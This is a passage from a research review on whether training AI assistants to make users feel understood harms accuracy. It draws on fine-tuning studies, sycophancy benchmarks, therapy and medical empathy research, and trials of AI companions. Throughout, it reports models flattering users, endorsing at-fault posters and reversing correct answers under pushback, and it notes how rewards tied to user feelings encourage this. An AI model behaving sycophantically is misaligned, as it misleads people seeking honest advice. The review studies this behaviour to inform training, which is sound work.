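| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 points | 6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Average | 6.3 points | 5.9 points |

Warmth slightly increased the accuracy losses of two models but had no effect overall. Shi and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell mainly because the models were trained on long chats and tested on short factual questions.

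This is a serious objection, but it doesn't refute the Oxford result. Shi and colleagues used only small models, and the one small model in the Oxford study whose general knowledge suffered was also an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models may tolerate fine-tuning better, as the cold control suggests. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write free replies. Warmth training in the Oxford study had mostly left multiple-choice knowledge intact. Shi and colleagues did test for sycophancy, but Llama resisted it only 3.7% of the time before training, so warmth could hardly have made it worse.

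They next built a smaller training set whose prompts resembled the tests, and again had a language model write warm replies to them. Average accuracy on the same three tests now fell by about half a point, so a model can learn a warm style with little loss of accuracy. But the three models' honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states when asked neutrally. Warmth may not have caused those drops, because MASK scores moved a lot in all of these experiments, sometimes upwards, and this experiment had no version with neutral replies. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's title that empathy is not to blame.

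Shi and colleagues also gave the Oxford study's warmth instructions to GPT-4o-mini, without retraining it. Its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%, though some of the drop may be because the marking required an exact match. With instructions to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it scored 75%. These instructions also made its replies to counselling questions sound less empathic than usual, apparently because it overapplied the warning against "unnecessary warmth".

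### Why warmth might affect accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the conflict between warmth and accuracy from human writing. People soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so warm language tends to occur alongside a reluctance to contradict. A model trained to produce more warm language may also become more reluctant to contradict. They also raise the possibility that human raters rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and that fine-tuning for warmth strengthens the habit this created.

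Either explanation predicts more errors when a correct answer would contradict the user, which fits the results for false beliefs. Both explanations also fit the larger effect of sadness, since people are gentler with someone who is struggling. But the largest loss on plain questions was on MedQA, where the user had expressed no belief for the assistant to contradict, so something else must have contributed. The rewriting may have changed more than the tone, for instance by making replies vaguer, and a check of 50 messages might not reveal that.

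### From warm wording to felt understanding

The Oxford study measured warmth using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A reply's score was based on how much more likely its wording was, according to GPT-2, to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". People confirmed that the warm models' replies seemed warmer, but nobody reported feeling understood. The measure isn't a good guide even to perceived empathy. When Shi and colleagues had people rate pairs of replies, the measure picked the reply they found more empathic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o acting as a judge.

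A reward for felt understanding would therefore change more than this study's training did. It could improve an assistant's grasp of the user's situation, which might offset some of the errors that come with warmth. It could also encourage agreement directly, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o not to change the content. The study shows what may happen to the extent that such a reward makes the wording warmer. The findings apply most directly to companies that fine-tune an existing model into a companion with similar methods, and less to large developers, whose training can also reward correct answers. All five models date from 2024, and none of the later studies repeated the warmth training on a leading model of 2026.

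Shi and colleagues came closer to this report's question by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PERM's reward. Empathy in counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and the MASK honesty score from 26% to 20%, despite PERM's penalty for flattery. The judge that applies this penalty has no correct answer to compare a reply with. TruthfulQA and mathematics scores stayed the same. This was a single run with no neutral comparison, so, as with the Oxford study, other training might have lowered the scores by a similar amount.

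Factual questions also don't test much of what matters in personal advice. Cheng (2025) points out that a model can reject what someone says and still tell them what they want to hear. For example, it can assure a user who fears they did something wrong that they did what was right for them. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that their warm models also affirmed people too readily in personal-advice scenarios.

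In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with RLVER's reward, the simulated user's final emotion score. They varied only the share of simulated users who secretly wanted validation. That share is 24.6% in RLVER's own scenarios, which matches the share of characters who want either praise or agreement that they are not at fault. The trained models then replied to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Half of the posters had been at fault.

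When training included no validation-seekers, the model told 34% to 36% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, about the same as the 34% before training. Each ten-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the simulated users raised that rate by three to four points. So rewarding simulated users' feelings made the model more likely to excuse people only when some of those users wanted validation. The measure also separates agreement from warmth, because a kind reply that names the poster's fault doesn't count as an endorsement.

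The model hadn't lost the ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues showed this with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily they say yes. If $H$ is the share of blameless posters whom the model endorses, $F$ is the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses, and $z$ is the inverse of the bell-curve function $\Phi$,

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

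A higher $d'$ means the model better distinguishes blameless posters from at-fault ones, and a lower $c$ means it endorses posters more readily, whether or not they are at fault. Before training, the model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, so $d'$ was about 0.69 and $c$ about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered $c$ by 0.46 and, if anything, raised $d'$ slightly. With those changes, the model would endorse about 79% of blameless posters and 50% of at-fault ones.

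Asking the assistant to be blunt barely helped in this experiment. Endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they didn't. The training had taught the model to apply one standard to everyone, because opening messages usually didn't show what a user wanted.

Replacing the emotion score with a general rating of the whole dialogue reduced the effect only from 17 to 13 points. The rater had no information about what the simulated user wanted, but it could read the user's reactions.

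### Warmth without agreement

If warmth and agreement tend to occur together, developers can try to train or instruct models to separate them. Shi and colleagues trained models on replies whose tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Compared with training on warm replies for every task, this raised honesty scores on MASK for all three models. It also raised the share of sycophancy questions on which Llama resisted agreeing from 3.7% to 9.6%, though Llama still agreed about nine times out of ten. Empathy gains were smaller or absent. Choosing the tone by type of task is also crude, since the message about the sister needs both comfort and correction.

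*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 separately for sycophancy and for failure to acknowledge the user's feelings and choices properly. A simulated user put pressure on the assistant over five messages, and a judge looked for sycophancy in 390 scenarios and for the other failure in 110 more. Eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios. Nearly all of the failures came after the first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed them. The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first and, for four models, a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth.

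| Model | Prompt | Sycophantic | Mishandled feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Both | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

An assistant can become much less sycophantic without becoming colder. But the combined prompt still left more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt, by 5 to 18 percentage points across the four models, so some tension between warmth and accuracy remains. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined prompt with their own scoring rules in mind and selected scenarios likely to provoke failures, so the percentages are useful for comparing prompts but don't show how often these models are sycophantic in ordinary use.

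Another option is to rephrase the user's message before answering it. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions, and more still when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. For example, "I'm sure I should cut my sister off" would become a question about whether to cut her off. This doesn't limit how warm the answer can be. The finding about first-person statements also suggests that the Oxford study was a fairly demanding test, since its false beliefs all began with something like "I think".

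### Sycophancy in real requests for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million real conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier labeled Claude's behavior sycophantic in 9% of these, rising to 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that someone else was in the wrong based only on the user's account.

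Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%. Anthropic thinks this happens because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and hears only one side, but it didn't test the effect of empathy. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, it explains little of why sycophancy was more common there. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations and 15% of others, which at the overall rates would add only about half a point of sycophancy. The actual gap was around 16 points. Hearing only the user's side is a plausible explanation for the rest.

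Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations that imitated the ways users push back, and trained its next models on them. In a difficult test, the new model had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationships as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Another Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic doesn't credit the new data with the whole improvement because much else had changed between the two versions. When a user asked whether their texts seemed clingy and then objected to the answer, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed itself. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This reply disagreed with the user and showed a closer reading of what they had written.

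In that training, a separate copy of Claude judged pairs of replies against Anthropic's written principles for the model, and the user's reaction didn't affect the score. Users who push back usually don't feel understood, so rewarding the feeling of being understood would tend to favour giving in to them. Claude was already most likely to give in when users pushed back.

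## Among people, does feeling understood go with better outcomes?

People who feel understood by their therapist tend to benefit more from therapy, which is the best reason to think the feeling might be worth training on. Studies of medical care and close relationships also find some benefits, though the evidence on medical care is mixed. All of this research is about help from other people.

### Therapists and their clients

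*Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) combined studies that had measured both a therapist's empathy and the outcome of therapy, such as a fall in symptoms, a rating of improvement or the client's satisfaction. Across 59 groups of clients, totaling 3,599 people, the average correlation between empathy and outcome was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.34). An update, *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018), covered 82 groups and 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33). The link generally held across types of therapy and clients' problems, although its strength varied a lot between studies.

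A correlation of 0 means no linear relation between two quantities, and 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. With a correlation of 0.28, clients who are one standard deviation above average for their therapist's empathy are, on average, 0.28 standard deviations above average for outcome. Or suppose that we pick two clients at random and bet that the one with the higher empathy score did better. If both quantities follow bell curves, the chance of winning is

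$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(0.28)}{\pi} \approx 0.59$$

So the bet succeeds about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Empathy accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes, which is the square of the correlation.

That association is modest, but the quality of the working relationship between therapist and client, which many therapists consider essential, predicts outcomes about as well. A weak signal can also be useful for training, because a developer can average it over many conversations. Whether raising the score would improve outcomes matters more than how strong the signal is.

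The 2011 review also compared different ways of measuring empathy. The last column below applies the formula above to each correlation.

| Who or what measured empathy | Results pooled | Correlation with outcome | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's rating | 38 | 0.32 | 60% |
| An observer's rating | 27 | 0.25 | 58% |
| The therapist's own rating | 11 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Empathic accuracy | 5 | 0.08 | 53% |

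The correlation for accuracy was not significantly different from zero and was significantly lower than the correlation for clients' ratings. In the 2018 update, every kind of rating again predicted outcomes better than accuracy did. Mad in America, a mental health webzine, reports that clients' ratings were again the best predictor.

These results favour training on users' feeling of being understood. If the same pattern held for AI assistants, a developer who replaced users' reports with a test of how accurately the assistant understood those users would lose the better signal. The results also give some support to asking the people being helped instead of third-party raters, though the gap between clients and observers could be due to chance.

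But the accuracy measures were crude. Therapists typically filled in a personality questionnaire or symptom list as they thought the client would, and researchers compared the two sets of answers. A therapist could predict that a client would tick "often tense" without grasping why she was upset that day. Ickes's method, which tests guesses about particular moments, comes closer to what a good listener does. In 2011, Elliott and colleagues knew of no study that had used it to predict therapy outcomes. So the five results are weak evidence that understanding a client correctly doesn't matter.

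Clients' ratings also have an advantage over accuracy scores in predicting outcomes, because the same client often rates both the therapist and the outcome. Someone who is generally pleased with therapy will tend to rate both highly. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction partly overlaps with empathy as a concept, and they found slightly stronger correlations for broad outcome measures of this kind. The overlap can't easily explain the whole link between empathy and outcomes, since observers' ratings also predicted outcomes.

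Clients' ratings of how well a therapist understands them also reflect other parts of the relationship. In an early review of more than 20 studies, ratings of a therapist's empathy correlated at 0.62 with ratings of genuineness and 0.53 with ratings of positive regard. A client who reports feeling understood may largely be reporting a good relationship.

Outward signs of understanding seem to predict very little by themselves. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) examined responses that therapists use to show they have understood, such as paraphrasing what the client just said. Across 43 groups of clients, therapists' use of these reflections had almost no relation to what clients said next, how the session went or how therapy turned out, with an overall correlation of at most 0.02.

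The studies counted reflections without judging how good they were, so skilful ones may still help. In an unskilful example from the paper, a therapist guessed at what lay behind a client's feelings of failure. The client was silent, sighed, waited almost nine more seconds and said no. A therapist can learn from a reaction like that, and Elliott and colleagues recommend correcting a reflection when the client seems hesitant. But an assistant that had learned only to produce reflections would have learned a behaviour that doesn't predict success.

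### Which causes which?

Clients may feel understood because they are getting better. Someone whose panic attacks have stopped might well credit the therapist with understanding them, even if the attacks would have stopped without therapy.

Some clients are also easier to understand, such as those who talk openly about their feelings. Early studies found that therapists were more empathic towards clients who had fewer problems to begin with. Both kinds of client might have done well with any therapist. The 2018 paper concludes, according to Mad in America, that empathy may depend on the client as much as on the therapist.

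The correlation could also understate the effect of empathy. If every therapist in a study is about equally empathic, empathy can't explain why some clients do better than others, even if it helps all of them a lot. Elliott and colleagues describe a study that found no significant link, but most of its therapists had scored below the level of empathy considered effective.

Researchers can't ethically assign people in distress to a therapist who makes no effort to understand them, but they can compare therapists who differ in skill. The randomized trial *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* did this with 23 therapists, who each saw two student clients for seven sessions. Clients improved more with therapists who had strong interpersonal skills, while the therapists' training status made a negligible difference. This supports the view that how a therapist relates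 to clients affects the outcome. However, therapists with strong interpersonal skills probably do many things better, so the trial can't show that feeling understood caused the improvement.

Medical trials come closer to testing empathy itself, because researchers can train some practitioners, but not others, to communicate more empathically. A 2018 review led by Howick found seven such trials. According to *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, they covered chronic pain, anxiety, distress among people with cancer, irritable bowel syndrome and satisfaction after primary care visits. Patients of the trained practitioners did better by an average of 0.18 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.32).

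By the same calculation as for the AI ratings, a patient of a trained practitioner would do better than a patient of an untrained one about 55% of the time. This effect is small, but a course may only slightly change how understood patients feel, so the feeling itself could matter more than the figure suggests. Unlike the therapy correlations, the trials are evidence of cause and effect. But the training changed what practitioners did. They may have asked better questions or learned more about the patient's illness, so the trials don't separate the effect of feeling understood from the effect of the practitioner understanding the case better.

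### When satisfied patients did worse

The best-known evidence against relying on patients' feelings comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which followed 51,946 American adults who had taken part in a national health survey. Respondents reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect for what they said and spent enough time with them. They also rated their health care overall. The researchers combined the five answers into a satisfaction score, which is broader than felt understanding but clearly related to it.

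They compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, illness, earlier medical spending and many other factors. In the following year, the most satisfied patients cost 8.8% more to treat, had 9.1% higher drug costs and had 12% higher odds of being admitted to hospital. Among the 36,428 patients with data on deaths, the most satisfied also died at a 26% higher rate (5% to 53%) over an average of almost four years. Fewer than 4% of all patients died, so this is roughly one extra death per hundred people.

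Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by giving them tests and treatments they request but don't need, some of which do harm. Earlier research supports parts of this explanation. Patients are more satisfied when doctors grant their requests, and doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. This would be a medical form of sycophancy, rewarded by the patient's approval.

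The study's finding about deaths is its least convincing. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, propose several methodological reasons for it, and Hays (2015), in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, gives a longer critique. Sicker patients may get more of a doctor's time and therefore be more satisfied. The estimated effect also seems implausibly large to Hays, because it would make a good experience of care more dangerous than a major chronic disease. More than half of the patients who began in the most satisfied quarter reported worse experiences a year later, so the first answers may reveal little about patients' care in the years before they died.

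Fenton and colleagues anticipated the argument about sicker patients. Satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health on average, and the link with mortality grew stronger when the researchers excluded people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases. But the most satisfied patients were also more likely than others to rate their health as either poor or excellent. Adjusting for what a survey records can't remove every difference in how ill people are.

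Hays also presents a reanalysis of the same data by Xu and colleagues, which separated deaths that good health care could have prevented from those it couldn't. The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher rate of unpreventable deaths and a 23% higher rate of preventable ones. Only the first result was statistically significant, but there were far fewer preventable deaths, so the reanalysis doesn't rule out an effect on them. Still, the similar increase in unpreventable deaths suggests that illness, rather than doctors pleasing patients, explains much of the pattern.

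The reanalysis also took the survey questions one at a time, comparing patients who answered "always" with everyone else:

| What the doctor always did | Death rate relative to other patients |
|---|---|
| Listened carefully | 0.98 |
| Showed respect | 1.05 |
| Explained things clearly | 1.09 |
| Spent enough time | 1.17 |

Only the last result was significant, and doctors have good reason to spend longer with people who are seriously ill. Listening carefully, the item closest to felt understanding, had almost no relation to mortality. But *A price tag on clinical empathy?* (Howick, Mittoo and colleagues, 2020) cites observational evidence that empathic care reduces mortality, though unmeasured differences between patients could also distort that evidence.

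So the study shows that patients' satisfaction doesn't always reflect the quality of their care, but not that feeling listened to is dangerous. Fenton and colleagues cite a study of vulnerable older patients in which satisfaction had no relation to the technical quality of their care. They also note that doctors can refuse a request and keep the patient satisfied by addressing the worry behind it, but that this takes longer. The candid reply about the sister takes a similar approach. For a doctor short of time, or a model that earns the same reward either way, it is easier to give people what they ask for.

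### Feeling understood and admitting mistakes

Research on close relationships offers a more encouraging result. Reis, whose work on responsiveness gave the field its main account of felt understanding, found with colleagues in 2018 that feeling understood made people less certain that they were right. He describes the research in Science Trends' *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*. Intellectual humility here means recognising one's limits and being open to the possibility of being wrong. The result bears directly on sycophancy, because if feeling understood made people more certain, training an assistant to produce the feeling would be risky even when its advice was sound.

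In three experiments, Reis and colleagues used one of two methods to make people feel more or less understood and valued. Some participants wrote about a time when someone close to them had been either responsive or unresponsive. Others listed either two or ten kind things their partner had done in the past week. Almost anyone can think of two, but people who struggle to reach ten often begin to wonder whether their partner cares enough.

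In the first experiment, students compared themselves with the average student on 23 traits. In the second, adults rated how much responsibility they took for 26 household chores. In the third, people saw the answers to 13 trivia questions and said what they would have guessed. In all three, people who had been led to feel more understood and valued inflated themselves less, making more modest comparisons, claiming less credit for chores and being less inclined to think they had known the answers all along.

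Reis and colleagues also had students keep a diary for two weeks. On days when the students felt more understood and appreciated, they said they were more open to opinions that contradicted their own. Something similar may happen with new acquaintances. In *Conversations for Change* (Thorson, Beck and colleagues, 2023), 937 people had weekly guided conversations for four weeks, and intellectual humility increased more among those who felt a stronger affinity with their partner.

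If this is right, feeling understood might help the user who fell out with their sister consider the sister's side. It would then make honest advice easier to accept.

But the experiments compared feeling appreciated with feeling neglected, so part of the difference may come from neglect making people defensive. They also combined being understood with being valued. Most importantly, participants were thinking about real people who knew them. The experiments didn't test what happens when someone feels understood only because a listener agrees with them. A user who hears only that the sister betrayed them may be open to another view but never hear one.

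### What else human listeners do

Therapists who make clients feel understood usually do more than that. Elliott and colleagues illustrate this with Mark, a waiter with severe anxiety who had spent years trying to become an actor. When he told his therapist that he feared he was falling apart, she replied that it was as if he didn't know himself any more. Her reply, which an AI assistant could easily have produced, soon made him feel understood, and he grew calmer.

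Mark also kept suggesting that his early relationship with his parents had something to do with his problems. The therapist missed this at first because her approach didn't focus on the past. When she took it up, he realised how neglected he had felt as a child, and his anxiety fell in later sessions. We can't tell from one case what caused the improvement, but this case shows that a client can feel understood before the therapist has grasped something that matters to him. If Mark had rated how understood he felt after the first session, his rating wouldn't have revealed what she had missed.

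Clients in the 2018 review had an average of 25 sessions, according to Mad in America. In that time, a client can find out whether the therapist remembers what they said and whether the therapist's suggestions work. Someone rating an assistant's first reply hasn't had that chance, so their report of feeling understood is less informative.

Human helpers also disagree with the people they help. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* describes challenging a client as a delicate step, and its effect may depend on how the therapist introduces it within the relationship. Feeling understood may therefore be valuable partly because it lets a therapist say something unwelcome. BACP, the British counselling association, reports that insight is the benefit clients describe most often. It cites a synthesis of more than 100 studies in which being known and cared for helped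 clients recognise patterns that were holding them back. An assistant that made users feel understood but never challenged them would lose that benefit.

Therapists sometimes have to withhold comfort. Nook and Zaki (2026), in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, discuss exposure therapy, in which people deliberately face what they fear. A therapist who shares too much of the client's anxiety may offer constant reassurance, which reinforces the client's belief that they can't cope alone. Therapists who describe themselves as more empathic tend to deliver exposure therapy less well. Nook and Zaki conclude that therapists should adjust their empathy to the goal instead of maximising it. Their concern here is sharing the client's emotions, and a therapist can do less of that and still understand the client.

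A simple model shows why all this matters for training. Suppose that how understood a client feels, $F$, is the sum of two things. One is $G$, the listener's grasp of the situation and what they do with it, including remembering, disagreeing and helping. The other is $M$, the listener's manner, including warm wording and agreement. The outcome, $Y$, depends on both, and on a great deal else, $e$:

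$$F = G + M, \qquad Y = aG + bM + e$$

Suppose also that $G$, $M$ and $Y$ each have a standard deviation of 1, and that $G$, $M$ and $e$ vary independently of one another. The correlation between feeling understood and the outcome is then

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A correlation of 0.28 means that $a$ and $b$ add up to about 0.4, but it doesn't reveal how much each contributes. Here are three invented possibilities, with the effect of a training process that raises $M$ by two standard deviations and leaves $G$ unchanged:

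| Effect of grasp ($a$) | Effect of manner ($b$) | Correlation | Change in outcome after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | +0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.28 | −0.2 |

In every row, users feel much more understood after training. Whether they are better off depends on $b$, which the therapy correlations don't measure. In real life, listeners who understand someone's situation well are probably also warmer than average, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

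A clinic that hired the therapists whose clients felt most understood would probably do its clients some good in all three cases, because the therapists it chose among would differ in both grasp and manner. Reinforcement learning may improve only an assistant's manner, and Goodhart's law then becomes a problem. The therapy research gives only a hint about the size of $b$. How often therapists paraphrased their clients, which is part of manner, was unrelated to how therapy turned out.

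## Does feeling understood by an AI leave people better off?

People who feel understood by an AI tend to be in a better mood for a short time, but trials lasting several weeks have found little lasting benefit. People also like an AI more when it agrees with them, even though its agreement can make their judgement worse.

### Mood and general well-being

The closest test so far is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. About 2,000 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The AI was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, in five versions that differed in how much their replies encouraged a relationship. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion, talked about themselves and made up personal experiences. The colder ones were formal and distant.

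The researchers created these versions by changing the model's internal workings instead of giving it written instructions. As the model processes text, it turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, $h$. They found a second list, $v$, that makes replies more relationship-seeking when added to the first:

$$h' = h + s\,v$$

The strength $s$ ran from −1 for the coldest version to 1 for the warmest. Users couldn't override this setting by asking the AI to behave differently, as they often can override written instructions. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from various companies and found that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a version with a strength of about 0.3.

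Each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how connected they felt to the AI, how aware it seemed of their thoughts and feelings, and whether it really understood them. The average of these ratings, a reasonable measure of felt understanding, was 10.3 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. People also felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, by 2.5 points out of 100. But after four weeks, the warm versions had made no difference to emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social contact, was also not significant (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10).

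The therapy research gives a yardstick for this result. Suppose that ratings of felt understanding have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess. If the correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes were entirely cause and effect, and applied here too, the warm versions should have improved well-being by

$$0.28 \times \frac{10.3}{25} \approx 0.12$$

standard deviations. A standard deviation of 30 points would give 0.10. Both figures are well above 0.05, the top of the interval for emotional health. The trial mainly changed the AI's manner, so it suggests that manner by itself does less for people than the therapy correlation might lead one to hope.

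The comparison is rough because therapy clients usually start unwell, so they have more room to improve than a cross-section of British adults. The warm versions may also have done harm that cancelled out a benefit. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of strengths.

Warmth also lost some of its appeal. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Felt understanding fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Yet each week people became sadder that their conversations were over, especially if they had been talking to a warm version. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They found the pattern in 23% of participants, and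 estimate that one more person develops it for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation would see the early appeal but not its decline or the growing sadness.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. Personal conversations made people feel 3.5 points more understood than political ones did, but left their emotional health slightly worse by comparison, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues doubt that the personal conversations did any direct harm. Relative to a separate group that had talked to the AI only once, people who discussed politics improved and people who discussed personal matters stayed the same. This comparison is weaker because participants weren't randomly assigned to the separate group, but it suggests that the personal conversations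 mainly took up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

People may follow an AI's personal advice without ending up better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, but they were no better off than the control group. Straight after the conversation, their well-being had been slightly lower than the control group's, by 0.09 on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02.

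GPT-4o gave the control group advice too, about hobbies, and 60% of that group reported following some of it. So the trial shows that discussing personal issues did no more lasting good than discussing hobbies. It can't show whether either was better than not talking to an AI, though well-being in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level by the follow-up.

For half of those who discussed a personal issue, GPT-4o had access to their questionnaire answers and details of their situation, which should have helped it understand them better. At the follow-up, this group's well-being was 0.05 higher than that of people whose AI lacked this information, but no higher than the control group's. Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants an AI that remembered earlier conversations, but found no effect on emotional or social health. Better information about a user may therefore help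 a little, but neither trial tested how accurately the AI understood users.

### Loneliness

The evidence that feeling understood by an AI helps people is strongest for short-term relief from loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues on AI companions, chatbots designed for an ongoing relationship. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-focused AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week of daily use, people kept getting this relief, but it didn't build up from day to day.

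De Freitas and his colleagues concluded that the companion reduced loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. Analyses of this kind usually multiply two numbers. If a companion raises the feeling of being heard by 2 points, and each extra point goes with a 3-point drop in loneliness, the researchers would attribute a 6-point drop to feeling heard. The first number is a causal effect because it comes from random assignment. The second is a correlation, and people whose loneliness lifted for some other reason might also have been more likely to say they felt heard.

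Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) tested whether a supportive chatbot could reduce loneliness over a longer period. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a chatbot named Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry.

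The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend. Li explains in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, an interview with Hepburn, that Sam acknowledged feelings, encouraged students to enjoy good news, asked follow-up questions and remembered earlier conversations. A language model scored about 2,000 of the daily conversations and rated Sam substantially more empathic than the human partners.

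Texting another student did students more good than chatting with Sam, although the human partners expressed less empathy. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Sam's users were in a less negative mood than the journal writers but no less lonely. When the researchers left the chats open after the two weeks, 33% of the students with human partners continued, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers.

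Li attributes the result to people's need to give support as well as receive it. The students expressed less empathy to Sam than to each other, perhaps because Sam had no troubles for them to help with. Another possibility is that some students simply made a friend, since about a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which could have made it easier for them to connect. He also questions whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, but Li's account resolves that question.

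The trial had around 100 students in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit from Sam. University students also have plenty of people to meet, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

The results from De Freitas and Li don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods. Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely when asked right after talking to a chatbot. Her trial's questionnaire asked about feeling left out or lacking companionship, and a pleasant chat that evening may not change those feelings.

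*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some typed, while others spoke to a version with either a professional or an emotionally engaging voice. After controlling for time spent with the chatbot, both voice groups were slightly less lonely at the end than the people who typed. The effect was −0.04 for the professional voice and −0.03 for the engaging one, so the more emotional manner had no visible advantage.

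Loneliness fell slightly across the trial, but everyone in it used a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused the fall. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier than others who had been equally lonely at the start. But the researchers didn't assign how long people spent, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to ChatGPT more. Li mentions other research from her laboratory in which people who relied on AI for companionship became lonelier over a year. Her coauthor Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use and loneliness may each increase the other, but warned that other changes in people's lives could be increasing both.

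### Mental health

Purpose-built apps have produced more encouraging results, though against a weaker comparison. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a trial of Flourish, an AI app that offers short well-being activities. Researchers gave 486 students at three American institutions either six weeks' access to the app or a place on a waiting list. De Freitas, describing what appears to be the same trial, reports that the app's users had better emotional and general well-being, were less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it.

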